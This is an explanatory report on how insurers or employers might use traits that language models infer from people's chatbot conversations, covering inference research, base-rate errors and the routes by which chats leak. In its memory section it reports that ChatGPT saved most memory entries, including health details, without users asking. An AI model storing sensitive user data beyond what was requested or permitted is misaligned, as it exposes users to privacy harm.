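# Insurance and employment discrimination through traits inferred from chatbot conversations

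## Why would an insurer or employer want to know what someone told a chatbot?

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can infer facts about people that they never mentioned, using what they write about a symptom, a bad month or a relative's illness. It would be discrimination through inferred traits if an insurer charged someone more, or an employer turned them down, because of such an inference. Companies have harvested and sold chat logs, the stored records of users' prompts and chatbots' replies, and researchers have measured how much a model can infer from conversations. An insurer could use these logs to price a policy, but no case has been documented.

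People tell chatbots a good deal about their health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had asked an AI tool about health in the past year, and 16% about mental health. Of those users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. In a second KFF (2026) poll, in May, monthly use was 29% of adults, up from 17% two years earlier. Privacy is part of the appeal, and 36% of users in the first poll said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. In the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey from June 2026, 18% of adults said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about.

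In the United States, that sense of privacy has little legal support. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Harvard Law Today in 2026 that using a chatbot is "not the equivalent of asking your doctor something", because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds hospitals and doctors but typically not chatbot companies. Doctors also choose which records to pass on, while nobody makes that selection for a chat log. Cohen gives the example of a patient with a breast mass, whose doctor sends the surgeon the scans but leaves out a decade-old psychiatric record.

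Life insurers can already ask applicants to release their medical records, so a chat log would be useful to them mainly if it contained something the records don't. Chat logs may often contain mental health information that is missing from medical records. Only 42% of people who had used AI for mental health told KFF that they followed up with a mental health professional. Some of the others may already have been in treatment, but for the rest, the chat log could be the only written record of the problem.

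### How a private insurer sets a price

A private insurer takes a fixed payment, the premium, and promises to pay out if an uncertain event happens, such as a death or a long illness. It cannot know which customers will claim, so it usually observes the losses of people with similar characteristics and relates the price to the group's average, according to the *Risk Classification Statement of Principles*. This 1980 booklet comes from the American Academy of Actuaries, a US professional body for the people who calculate insurance prices. Risk classification means sorting applicants into such groups and charging each group according to its expected claims. Underwriting is the insurer's decision about which of these existing groups an applicant belongs to, whether to cover them, and at what price and on what terms.

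A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on that decision. Suppose 1,000 people each buy $500,000 of life cover for one year. For 900 of them the chance of dying that year is 1 in 1,000, and for the other 100 it is 5 in 1,000. Leaving out the insurer's expenses and profit, expected claims are $500 for each low-risk person and $2,500 for each high-risk person. Charging each person their expected claims is what actuaries call actuarial fairness. If the insurer instead charges everyone the same price, it is $700. Low-risk people then pay $200 more than their expected claims so that high-risk people can pay $1,800 less, which is a cross-subsidy.

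Whether $2,500 is a fair price depends on what one thinks insurance is for. Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026) distinguish two ideas of solidarity in *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*. Technical solidarity, another name for actuarial fairness, means that each person's contribution to the pool matches their own likelihood of costing it money. Social solidarity means that people carry some of one another's costs out of a moral commitment to those who are worse off. They note that many European countries treat life insurance as a basic social good, partly because getting a mortgage can depend on it.

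Insurers also have a practical argument for classifying customers by risk, which is that it limits adverse selection. This happens when people who know they are high-risk buy more cover than others at a price that does not reflect their risk. Claims then exceed premiums, the insurer raises the price, and low-risk customers have a reason to leave. The American Academy of Actuaries gives the example of assessment societies in the early 1900s, some of which sold life insurance without charging older members more. Younger members left for cheaper competitors or went without insurance, prices rose for those who stayed, and some of them then left too. But age is a large risk factor that everybody knows about, and it is an empirical question whether hiding one rarer fact would do similar damage.

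Competition also pushes insurers to sort people into finer risk classes. A company that can identify the lower-risk people within a class can win them from its rivals by offering a better price. The Academy says the extra information should not cost more than it saves on the lower-risk class. A medical examination is slow and fairly expensive, while a language model can read months of conversation for very little money. If chat logs did predict claims, and an insurer could lawfully get them, the Academy's cost limit would not stop insurers from using them.

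Professional standards might not stop insurers either. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, a 2023 draft revision of the US standard, calls for a "rational explanation" of the link between a characteristic and the risk, but not proof that one causes the other. The Board does want actuaries to consider whether they can determine a characteristic objectively, either from verifiable facts or in a way that is hard to manipulate. It suggests that "blindness" may fail that test, while "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" does better. A model's guess that someone is depressed seems weaker on this test, and people who suspected that insurers were reading their chats could manipulate the result by writing more cheerfully.

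### Which policies depend on the buyer's health

Insurers commonly assess each applicant's risk individually before selling life insurance, disability insurance (which replaces income when illness or injury stops someone working) or long-term care insurance (which pays for help with daily living). Applicants answer questions about their health and, where the law permits, often about their parents' illnesses. The insurer may then offer the standard price, charge more, exclude a condition from coverage or refuse to insure the applicant.

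Health insurers, however, often may not set premiums according to a person's health. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has barred US insurers in the individual and small-group markets from refusing people or charging them more because of a medical condition, though premiums there can still vary with age, location, family size and tobacco use. Australian private health insurance and the compulsory basic policy in the Netherlands are community-rated, which means the premium may not vary with the buyer's health. Compulsory insurance makes it easier to keep healthy and sick people in the same pool, since healthy people cannot leave when the price exceeds their expected claims.

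The division between the two kinds of market has some exceptions. Some short-term US health plans still screen applicants by health, while life and disability cover that comes with a job often requires no health questions up to a set amount. One reason insurers can offer this, according to the American Academy of Actuaries, is that adverse selection is less likely when someone other than the insured person pays the premium. A conversation about a hereditary disease has little bearing on an Affordable Care Act premium, but it could matter a great deal for an individual disability policy.

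### What an employer has at stake

An employer bears some of the cost when an employee falls ill. It may owe sick pay, and it has to find someone else to do the work. In the United States, it often pays for a health plan too. When a large employer buys that plan from an insurer, the insurer can base the price on claims by that employer's own staff, a practice known as experience rating. Many large employers instead pay the claims themselves. One worker who has an expensive chronic illness, or whose child has one, can raise the employer's costs even though the worker's own contribution stays the same. Where taxes fund medical care, as in the United Kingdom, this motive mostly disappears, but the cost of absence remains.

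Employers also have fewer ways than insurers to act on a suspicion. An insurer can raise the premium or exclude one condition. An employer who fears that a candidate will be seriously ill in ten years cannot easily account for that in an offer, so the simplest response is to hire someone else, and the candidate may never learn why. The fear does not have to be well founded. A manager who thinks low mood predicts poor work can act on that belief without the claims data an insurer would want to see first.

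### One applicant, three conversations

Suppose a 40-year-old with no symptoms of any disease is applying for life insurance, disability insurance and a new job, and has discussed three subjects with a chatbot in recent months.

The applicant asked about Huntington's disease because a parent has it. Huntington's is a brain disease that gradually damages movement, thinking and mood, and it usually appears in middle age. No treatment modifies its course, according to Rensink and colleagues (April 2026). A single gene variant causes the disease, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting that variant. Reaching 40 without symptoms lowers that chance only somewhat. The applicant has not taken a predictive genetic test, which assesses the risk of a disease in someone who has no symptoms.

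The applicant also wrote about several weeks of low mood and has not seen a doctor about it. In another conversation, they asked how life insurance works.

The law may treat traits that users disclose in these conversations differently from traits that a model infers. A disclosed trait is a fact that the user states outright, such as the parent's diagnosis. An inferred trait is one that the user did not state but a model concludes is likely, such as clinical depression inferred from the applicant's messages about low mood. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, make a similar distinction between disclosure, which is what users communicate, and exposure, which is what a system can recover from it. They argue that ordinary remarks about work, relationships or living arrangements accumulate over a long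 conversation, and that users have trouble anticipating what those remarks reveal together.

A proxy is permitted data that can stand in for forbidden data because it predicts it. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes a hypothetical life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Group membership is not medical information, but members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers, which is presumably why membership was useful to the model.

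They use a statistical test to tell a proxy from a coincidence. If group membership stops predicting claims once the applicants' actual genetic risk is added to the model, membership was standing in for genes. If the applicants' race were added instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before. So the insurer would be using a proxy for genetic information but not for race, even though its prices fell more heavily on African Americans. This could happen without anyone at the company intending or even noticing it.

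The 40-year-old's question about life insurance could become a proxy in the same way. It contains no health information, and people ask it for ordinary reasons, such as a new mortgage. But if people who ask it are more likely than average to have had worrying news about their own or their family's health, a pricing model could learn to charge them more without any data that mentions Huntington's. Somebody could search the insurer's files for an inferred trait, such as a label of "probable depression", but a proxy may raise the price without creating any such label.

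### Why genetic law is the nearest comparison

Insurance law mostly lets insurers use facts that predict claims. Genetic law is the main exception, forbidding them to use such a fact even when the prediction is sound. European Union law has also barred insurers from pricing by sex since December 2012, but genetic law deals with the applicant's own situation, that of a healthy person predicted to become ill, often because a relative has been diagnosed. According to Rensink and colleagues, many of the rules for life and disability insurance were developed with Huntington's disease particularly in mind.

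The reasons for those rules apply fairly well to chatbots. People who fear for their insurance may avoid a genetic test they would otherwise want, and the same fear might stop people from asking a chatbot about their symptoms. Rensink and colleagues point out that people might instead feel pushed into testing, and lose their right not to know, if a good result earned a lower premium. A discount for handing over a reassuring chat log would create similar pressure.

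The comparison with genetic law has limits. Genetic statutes differ in whom they bind. In the United States, Prince and Schwarcz note, the federal statute covers health insurers and employers, while state rules on life, disability and long-term care insurance are inconsistent. These statutes also protect a category of information whose boundaries medicine is already blurring. Rensink and colleagues describe efforts to forecast when Huntington's symptoms will begin, which may combine the gene variant with brain scans and blood markers, and they ask whether the combined result still counts as genetic. A model's conclusion from a conversation is even less like a laboratory test. A statute that covers relatives' illnesses may protect the parent's diagnosis, but whether it also protects an estimate of the applicant's own risk will depend on its wording. Low mood is not genetic information under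 any of these laws, and life and disability insurers can commonly ask about depression directly. A legislature might use genetic law as a model for protecting the conversation about low mood, but the applicant cannot rely on it today.

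## What can be inferred from a person's chats, and how accurately?

A language model can build a profile of someone in steps, starting with facts they state and ending, in some products, with a stored note about them. Researchers have tested these steps on real ChatGPT histories that volunteers donated and on simulated conversations. They have learned a good deal about what people reveal and how well a model can guess their age, gender or country, but much less about whether it can tell from ordinary chats who is ill.

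### From a message to a profile

The first step in inferring traits is to collect what people say outright. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model flagged personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, and 12% concerned mood, personality or mental state. Physical health accounted for 4% and mental health conditions for 1.4%.

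A model can use context to infer facts that a person never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help her write an email requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model can make a plausible guess about all three from general information about workplaces. Some traits can be inferred more firmly than others. A model can use textbook genetics to infer the 40-year-old applicant's risk of Huntington's disease from the parent's condition. No such rule connects several weeks of low mood to clinical depression, so a model has to rely on weaker patterns to infer it.

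Robin Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could infer personal attributes from people's ordinary Reddit posts. Later researchers adapted the method to chatbot conversations.

Writing style and choice of topics also give clues to a person's traits. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, to infer the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer.

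Some of this came from real clues, such as Brazilians writing in Portuguese, but much of it came from stereotypes. The model tended to guess that people who asked technical questions were men, that people who wrote fluent English were American, and that people with contemporary interests were young. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men and did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. An insurer already knows an applicant's age and usually their sex, so it would gain little from these guesses. But they show that a model with a respectable average score can still fail almost completely for one group. Newer models may do better.

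A longer history helps with some traits more than others. When the model got gender or country right, it had typically reached its final answer within the first 5% of a user's messages, compared with 70% for age. But people revealed personal information throughout their histories, and the first half contained, on average, only 52% of the messages flagged as personal.

Chats do not clearly reveal more about a person than older kinds of data. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella compared ChatGPT histories with Google searches and YouTube activity. ChatGPT histories were the best predictor of age and education, but Google searches were better for income and YouTube searches were better for religion.

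### What a model can recover from one simulated conversation

The most detailed test of mental health inference used simulated people. Wang and colleagues drew 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey, with 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. One language model played each person and was instructed to treat personal information as private and not volunteer it. A second model played a supportive chatbot without access to the profile. The conversations averaged 12 messages from the simulated user. A model then read each transcript and gave up to three ranked guesses for each of 21 attributes, including age, occupation, medication and severity of depression.

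The model found enough evidence to guess roughly nine of 21 attributes per conversation. For those attributes, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Across all 21, it recovered 33% of the average profile on first guesses and 41% when any of the three could count. It recovered at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45%. Its most complete reconstruction matched 15 attributes of a married 43-year-old hospital practitioner with anxiety and depression who had received counselling in the past year.

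The figure of 239 uses the looser measure, which accepts a correct answer in any of three guesses. One of the six attributes was the person's level on a distress scale with only three levels, so three different guesses were certain to include the right one. The model still did well on the stricter measure, where its first guess about current or past mental health conditions was correct in 222 of the 240 conversations.

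A more serious problem is that these figures mix disclosed and inferred traits. The model got credit for a right answer whether the simulated user had stated the trait or only hinted at it. Wang and colleagues note that simulated users tended to state their age and marital status explicitly when these came up. Accuracy on inferred traits alone is therefore probably lower than 76.5%.

One large advantage of simulated users is that researchers know the right answer for every attribute without exposing a real patient. To see how realistic the simulated conversations were, Wang and colleagues compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence for almost the same number of attributes in each, 9.0 and 9.1, but the attributes differed.

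| Attribute | Simulated chats with evidence of it | Real counselling sessions with evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |
| Pregnancy status | 0% | 28.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method probably overstates how much real users reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about their demographics. The simulated users' emotions were also much steadier than those of real patients. Every simulated user came to the chatbot because something was troubling them, so the experiment cannot show what a model would infer about someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets.

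The model recovered about 40% of the profile at all three levels of distress, so someone going through a mildly difficult month exposed about as much as someone in serious distress. This finding is directly relevant to the applicant who wrote about low mood.

### Health information in real chat histories

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined health information in the chat histories of the same 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Llama-3.3-70B classified 21.31% of the users' 179,057 conversations as containing personal health data, a broad category. In about 40% of those conversations, the main disclosure was an age, gender or occupation given as background to a health question, and in another quarter it was diet, exercise, sleep or supplements. Symptoms made up 16%, and stigmatised conditions, including mental illness, sexually transmitted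 infections and substance use, made up 8%. Symptoms were therefore the main disclosure in about 3.4% of all conversations, an average of roughly six per user, and stigmatised conditions in about 1.7%.

These labels had fairly limited validation. Zaman and Hoque checked 200 cases by hand and judged the model right in 94% of them. They reviewed the model's label together with its explanation, which makes agreement easier than labelling the conversations independently. Most of the errors they report were confusions between categories, such as whether a message about a symptom and a local clinic belonged under symptoms or places of care.

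The larger problem is that the model was instructed to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result was the user's own unless the user explicitly said they were asking for someone else. The 94% therefore measures how well the model's labels matched the classification rules. Nobody asked the users whether they had the symptoms, so the 21.31% may include many questions about other people.

### Memory entries as stored profiles

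Some chatbots also keep notes about their users. ChatGPT's original memory feature saved short entries, such as a user's job or a plan they had mentioned, and used them in later conversations. An insurer that obtained these entries would find them more convenient than months of chat logs.

Users rarely asked for these notes. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 entries in the data of 766 users, and 95.36% of the entries followed a message that contained no request to remember anything. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same share, 96%, among 2,050 entries from 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. But 35% of the participants in that study had health information in their ChatGPT memory. The 35% is approximate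 because GPT-4o classified the entries, and it matched human annotators on 74% of the judgements about personal data that they checked.

Zaman and Hoque argue that chatbot memory turns passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. One of their example entries records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever", and another is about outpatient treatment for opioid use disorder. The worry is reasonable, since a cough that cleared up in a week can stay in the profile for years, and someone reading the entry cannot see what the user originally asked.

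But the evidence that this happens systematically is weak. It consists of selected examples, in which a model had replaced identifying details to protect the users. Zaman and Hoque's own counts suggest the opposite, since symptoms fell from 16% of health disclosures in the conversations to 4% of those in memory, and stigmatised conditions fell from 8% to 5%. The memory figures are also inconsistent. Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of entries, but the model gave 82% of entries its lowest risk score, which the instructions reserve for text with no personal health data. The true share could be closer to 18%.

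Most entries reflect what users wrote. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each entry with the user's history, and it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Support for some of that 9% may have been in uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access.

OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's memory feature. According to Zaman and Hoque, by September 2026 ChatGPT kept by default a "Memory Summary" that did not show users specific entries, and the entries no longer appeared to be in the data users could export. This makes it harder for users to check what ChatGPT has retained and for researchers to repeat these studies.

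### Depression, cognitive decline, personality and pregnancy

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) uses chat histories from 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, who also completed a standard questionnaire on recent depressive symptoms. The study compared the 195 people who scored at or above a common cut-off with the 571 who scored below it. It examined features including when people used ChatGPT and how often they wrote "I" or absolute words, and it tested whether language alone could predict the score. It describes the labels produced by a language model as exploratory and does not use them to classify individual users.

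Other researchers want a score for each individual. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) gives a medical reason. Patients are supposed to fill in depression questionnaires repeatedly, but those who are more depressed tend to drop out sooner, so the remaining answers make treatment look more successful than it is. A model could estimate severity from conversations people already have with mental health apps. This would help clinicians notice when someone was getting worse, but the same tool would give an insurer an estimate the applicant never agreed to provide.

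Research on cognitive decline uses conversations that are less like everyday chats. In *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (2026), researchers used a chatbot designed to interview older people and tried to predict whether participants felt their own thinking had declined. A reliable version of this would interest long-term care insurers. But a structured interview draws out far more relevant speech than an everyday chat, such as a request for a recipe, and people who feel their memory has worsened may not have dementia.

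Personality is the trait with the most published results, and they are modest. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three levels of each trait. It beat chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, accuracy rose by 44% relative to the baseline when the conversations were about relationships and personal reflection. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews, in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, that the model did better with longer histories and that its best accuracy was 61%. Random guessing among three equally common levels would be right about 33% of the time.

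Chatbots infer personality more accurately from conversations designed to reveal it. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found an average correlation of 0.44 between inferred and self-reported traits when the chatbot was trying to draw out personality, and 0.22 in more natural conversation. Squaring these correlations shows that the inferred traits accounted for about 20% and 5% of the variation in self-reported traits. An employer would therefore probably learn more from a chatbot that interviewed candidates than from their old chats. But results from interviews vary widely. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier work that found an average correlation of 0.37 across more than 3 million job interview transcripts. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) also tested models on real interviews, and the best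 model's correlation was only 0.04 for whether someone gets nervous easily and slightly below zero for whether they are outgoing.

There is very little evidence on how accurately a model can infer pregnancy. The model in the simulation by Wang and colleagues made no guess about pregnancy in any of the 240 conversations. It guessed in 28% of the real counselling sessions, but those transcripts had no record of who was pregnant, so the accuracy of its guesses is unknown. The difficulty may vary a great deal with what a person asks. A question about which medicines are safe in the second trimester is close to a disclosure, while a question about nausea could come from almost anyone.

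### When the symptom belongs to someone else

A model can interpret a message correctly and still attribute it to the wrong person. This error matters a great deal to an applicant, because health questions are often about a partner, a child, a friend or a patient. Zaman and Hoque instructed their model to treat a symptom as the user's own unless told otherwise. That is a reasonable shortcut for measuring privacy risk, but it would be a poor way to assess an individual. If someone asked "what causes a tremor in one hand?" on behalf of a spouse, the tremor would be recorded as the user's own.

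For a hereditary disease, it also matters which relative is ill. A parent's Huntington's disease affects the user's own genetic risk, but a spouse's doesn't. If a model mistook the parent's diagnosis for the user's own, it would treat a risk of less than 50% as a certainty.

Curiosity is just as hard to distinguish from personal concern. Dash and colleagues developed a privacy tool that removes the personal element from a user's question, for example by changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The second version protects the user because a worried parent or a student writing an essay might ask the same thing. A model that infers drug use from that question will therefore often be wrong about them.

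Fiction and pasted text cause similar mistakes. One user in the same study asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a character in a story, a more interesting occupation, and ChatGPT saved a memory that the user had a new job as creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, a participant pasted in a job description, and the researchers' system took a detail from it to be true of the participant. The system also treated another participant's single request as a continuing habit.

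Shared accounts are another problem because all of these studies treat each account as one person. If a teenager uses a parent's account to ask about self-harm, a model that reads the whole history may attribute the question to the parent.

Carers, nurses, medical students and crime writers are more likely than most applicants to be wrongly labelled as unhealthy, because they ask more often about illness, drugs and death. A longer chat history will not necessarily correct the mistake, since more of a carer's questions about a husband's illness may only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

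### How people react to inferences about them

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. Each person rated about 12 inferences, half of which they had picked themselves. The system selected the rest, prioritising those it classified as most sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate and their comfort as 4 out of 5 on average. Most reacted with more curiosity than distress.

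Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She had not expected the system to be able to infer that from her conversations. Slightly more cases of discomfort came from inaccurate inferences (22) than from accurate ones (15).

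The participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the information. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside apps used it to take actions on their behalf. Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about insurers or employers. But the participants objected to companies outside their agreement with the chatbot provider, and an insurer setting their premium seems to fit that description at least as well as an advertiser. With only 18 participants, most of them daily users of AI, the averages may not represent the public.

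### What it means when a model flags someone

Even a model that performs well in a study can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 10,000 people apply for disability insurance and 500 of them (5%) have depression. A model screens their chats with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of those with depression, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of those without it. These figures are hypothetical, but a screening tool that achieved them would be fairly good.

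The model flags 400 of the 500 people with depression. It also flags 10% of the other 9,500, which is 950 people. Of the 1,350 people it flags, only 400 have depression:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

About 70% of the people labeled "probable depression" would not have depression. People without depression outnumber those with it by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more wrong labels than there are true cases.

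The share of flagged people who have the condition depends heavily on how common it is in the group. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, 25% of participants scored at or above the cut-off. In a group like that, 73% of the same hypothetical model's flags would be correct. Wang and colleagues deliberately took a third of their profiles from people in serious distress. Accuracy figures from samples like these can make a tool look much more dependable than it would be among ordinary applicants.

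An insurer might still find the label useful because insurers set prices for groups. In the example, 30% of the flagged applicants have depression, compared with about 1% of the rest. If depression doubled a person's expected claims from $500 to $1,000 a year, average expected claims would be about $648 in the flagged group and $506 among everyone else. That difference is much smaller than the doubling that one might expect from the label, and 950 people without depression would be in the more expensive group.

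That calculation also assumes that the label is linked to claims, which none of these experiments tested. They measured accuracy against questionnaires, survey profiles and users' own judgements. A depression questionnaire usually covers the past two weeks, while a disability policy can last for decades, and many people who feel low this month will never make a claim. To find out whether chats predict claims, an insurer would need the chat histories of many customers and records of who later died or stopped working.

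An incorrect label can also still predict insurance claims. A model might label someone as depressed when they are exhausted from caring for a sick parent, and that strain could make them more likely to stop working and file a claim.

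## How could chats or inferences reach an insurer or employer?

Some chats have already reached data brokers, companies that sell personal data they did not collect directly from the people it describes. Data could reach an insurer or employer from a broker or from the chatbot itself. Researchers have documented some of these possible routes better than others. Depending on the route, the insurer or employer might receive a whole chat log, a marketing segment such as "likely to have anxiety", or a few answers on a quote form.

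The status of each route below describes how far the data is known to travel, or may travel under current terms. Using the data against an applicant remains hypothetical on every route.

| Route | Status | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extensions that copy chats | Documented as far as brokers and marketers | Full chat logs, under a pseudonym |
| Trackers on chatbot websites | Documented as far as advertising and analytics companies | Usually a title or link, sometimes the text, often with an email address |
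| Advertising in chatbots | Permitted by current terms | Total views and clicks, and perhaps a segment |
| Insurers' quoting apps in chatbots | Documented for car and home insurance | The details needed for a quote |
| An insurer's own chatbot | Documented for service and claims | Full chat log, with a name |
| Accounts provided by an employer | Permitted by current terms | Full chat log, with a name |
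| Court orders | Documented in other kinds of case | Relevant chats, or de-identified logs |
| Public links and breaches | Documented | Full chat logs, sometimes with a name |
| Sale of a chatbot company | Awaiting court approval in one case | Full chat logs, linked to accounts |

### Browser extensions that copy and sell chats

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a web browser, and many can read whatever is on the page. Koi, a security company, reported in December 2025 that a free extension called Urban VPN Proxy had been copying its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since July. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher. The eight extensions had over 8 million users in total.

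When someone opened a chatbot's website, the extension inserted a script that intercepted the traffic between the page and the chatbot's servers. It copied every prompt and reply, along with the time and a conversation identifier, and sent them to Urban VPN. This continued even when the VPN was off, and the only way to stop it was to remove the extension. Browsers update extensions automatically, so people who had already installed it for its VPN got the copying feature without asking for it.

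Koi sells tools for detecting risky software, so it has an interest in alarming findings, but its researchers read the code and could describe the copying in detail. Their evidence for what happened to the copied data comes mainly from Urban VPN's privacy policy. The company said it shared browsing data, which it defined to include chatbot prompts and replies, with BiScience, an affiliated data broker that turned the raw data into commercial products. It added, "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes."

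Urban VPN had disclosed the practice, though not prominently. It mentioned "ChatAI communication" on its consent screen but presented the collection as a way to protect users, and it declared in its Chrome store listing that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. The figure of 8 million counts users of the extensions, some of whom may never have opened a chatbot in that browser. The extensions also had no access to conversations in a phone app.

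Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes two other browser extensions that posed as productivity tools and secretly collected conversations until they were removed. Some well-known companies collect chats openly. Tech Newsday's *Malicious browser extensions are harvesting ChatGPT conversations at massive scale* reports that the security firm Secure Annex found that extensions from Similarweb and Sensor Tower, which both sell data about online behaviour, gather AI conversations under updated terms of service. A January 2026 update allowed the collection of prompts, uploaded files and replies for analytics.

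Lee S. Dryburgh, an AI expert, examined what paying customers can see in a database of captured chats. It belonged to a "generative engine optimisation" company, which helps brands influence what chatbots say about them. In 205 searches, Dryburgh retrieved about 490 different prompts from at least 435 users, according to SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*, which summarises a report in The Register. The prompts included medical diagnoses, mental health problems and financial hardship. The database identified users only by pseudonyms but kept their words in full.

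Dryburgh's finding shows that a company can buy access to verbatim health disclosures without hacking anyone. Dryburgh was most alarmed by healthcare workers who had pasted in real patients' details, which means that someone could be in the database without ever having used a chatbot. The customers for this kind of product are mostly marketers, and Dryburgh did not report finding an insurer among them. Dryburgh was also looking for sensitive material, so the 490 prompts do not show how common it is in the database.

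### How a pseudonymous record could get a name

Companies that sell this kind of data commonly call it anonymous because they have replaced each user's name with a code. Briefly's *Chatbot data harvesting yields sensitive personal info* reports that the code in Dryburgh's database was a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. It is very hard to recover the data from the hash, but the same data always produces the same hash. If a seller computes its codes from email addresses, an insurer that has an applicant's email address could compute the applicant's code and look for a match. This won't work if the seller computes the codes from random numbers instead.

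The conversations can also identify a person. Many of the prompts that Dryburgh found contained real names, dates of birth or medical record numbers. The code also links all of one person's prompts together, so a single revealing prompt can identify who wrote the rest. If the 40-year-old applicant pastes a full CV into a chatbot to improve it for the new job, anyone who sees the linked prompts can tell who asked about a parent's Huntington's disease.

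Device identifiers can also link data to a named person. Koi cites earlier research showing that BiScience tied people's browsing histories to persistent device identifiers. A company that saw the same identifier when someone logged in or filled in a form could attach that person's name to the history.

An insurer could identify someone in the data more easily than a stranger could, because the application form gives it the person's name, date of birth, address and occupation. It only has to check whether that person is in the data. It could still match the wrong person, particularly if the name were common or several people shared a device.

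A broker might do the matching itself and sell only the result. Geoghegan and Winters (2025) report in *A Health Privacy Check-Up* that brokers already use browsing, purchases and location to sort people into segments such as "diabetes" and "likelihood of having anxiety". Adding chats would be a small technical step, but both that step and the sale of the resulting segments to insurers for pricing are hypothetical. US lawmakers have proposed banning the sale of health data, including data collected through AI services, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*.

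### Trackers on chatbot websites

Chats can also leak from the chatbot's own website. Like most commercial sites, chatbot sites often contain trackers, code from other companies that measures how people use a page or which adverts brought them there. Trackers typically send those companies the page's address and title. On a chatbot site, the title is often a summary of what the user asked, such as "Huntington's inheritance risk".

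In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, including some that specialise in health or legal advice. They created accounts, submitted ordinary and sensitive prompts, and recorded what the sites sent to other companies. Trackers received conversation titles from 21 of the sites and the exact words of prompts from nine. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address. A tracking company that receives an email address with a title or prompt can link a named person to the subject of a private conversation.

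Other researchers have found similar leaks, though most involved less than a full conversation. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots. Fifteen sent outside companies the conversation's web address or identifier, which does not reveal what the person wrote. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. ChatGPT sent a conversation identifier but none of the prompt's words.

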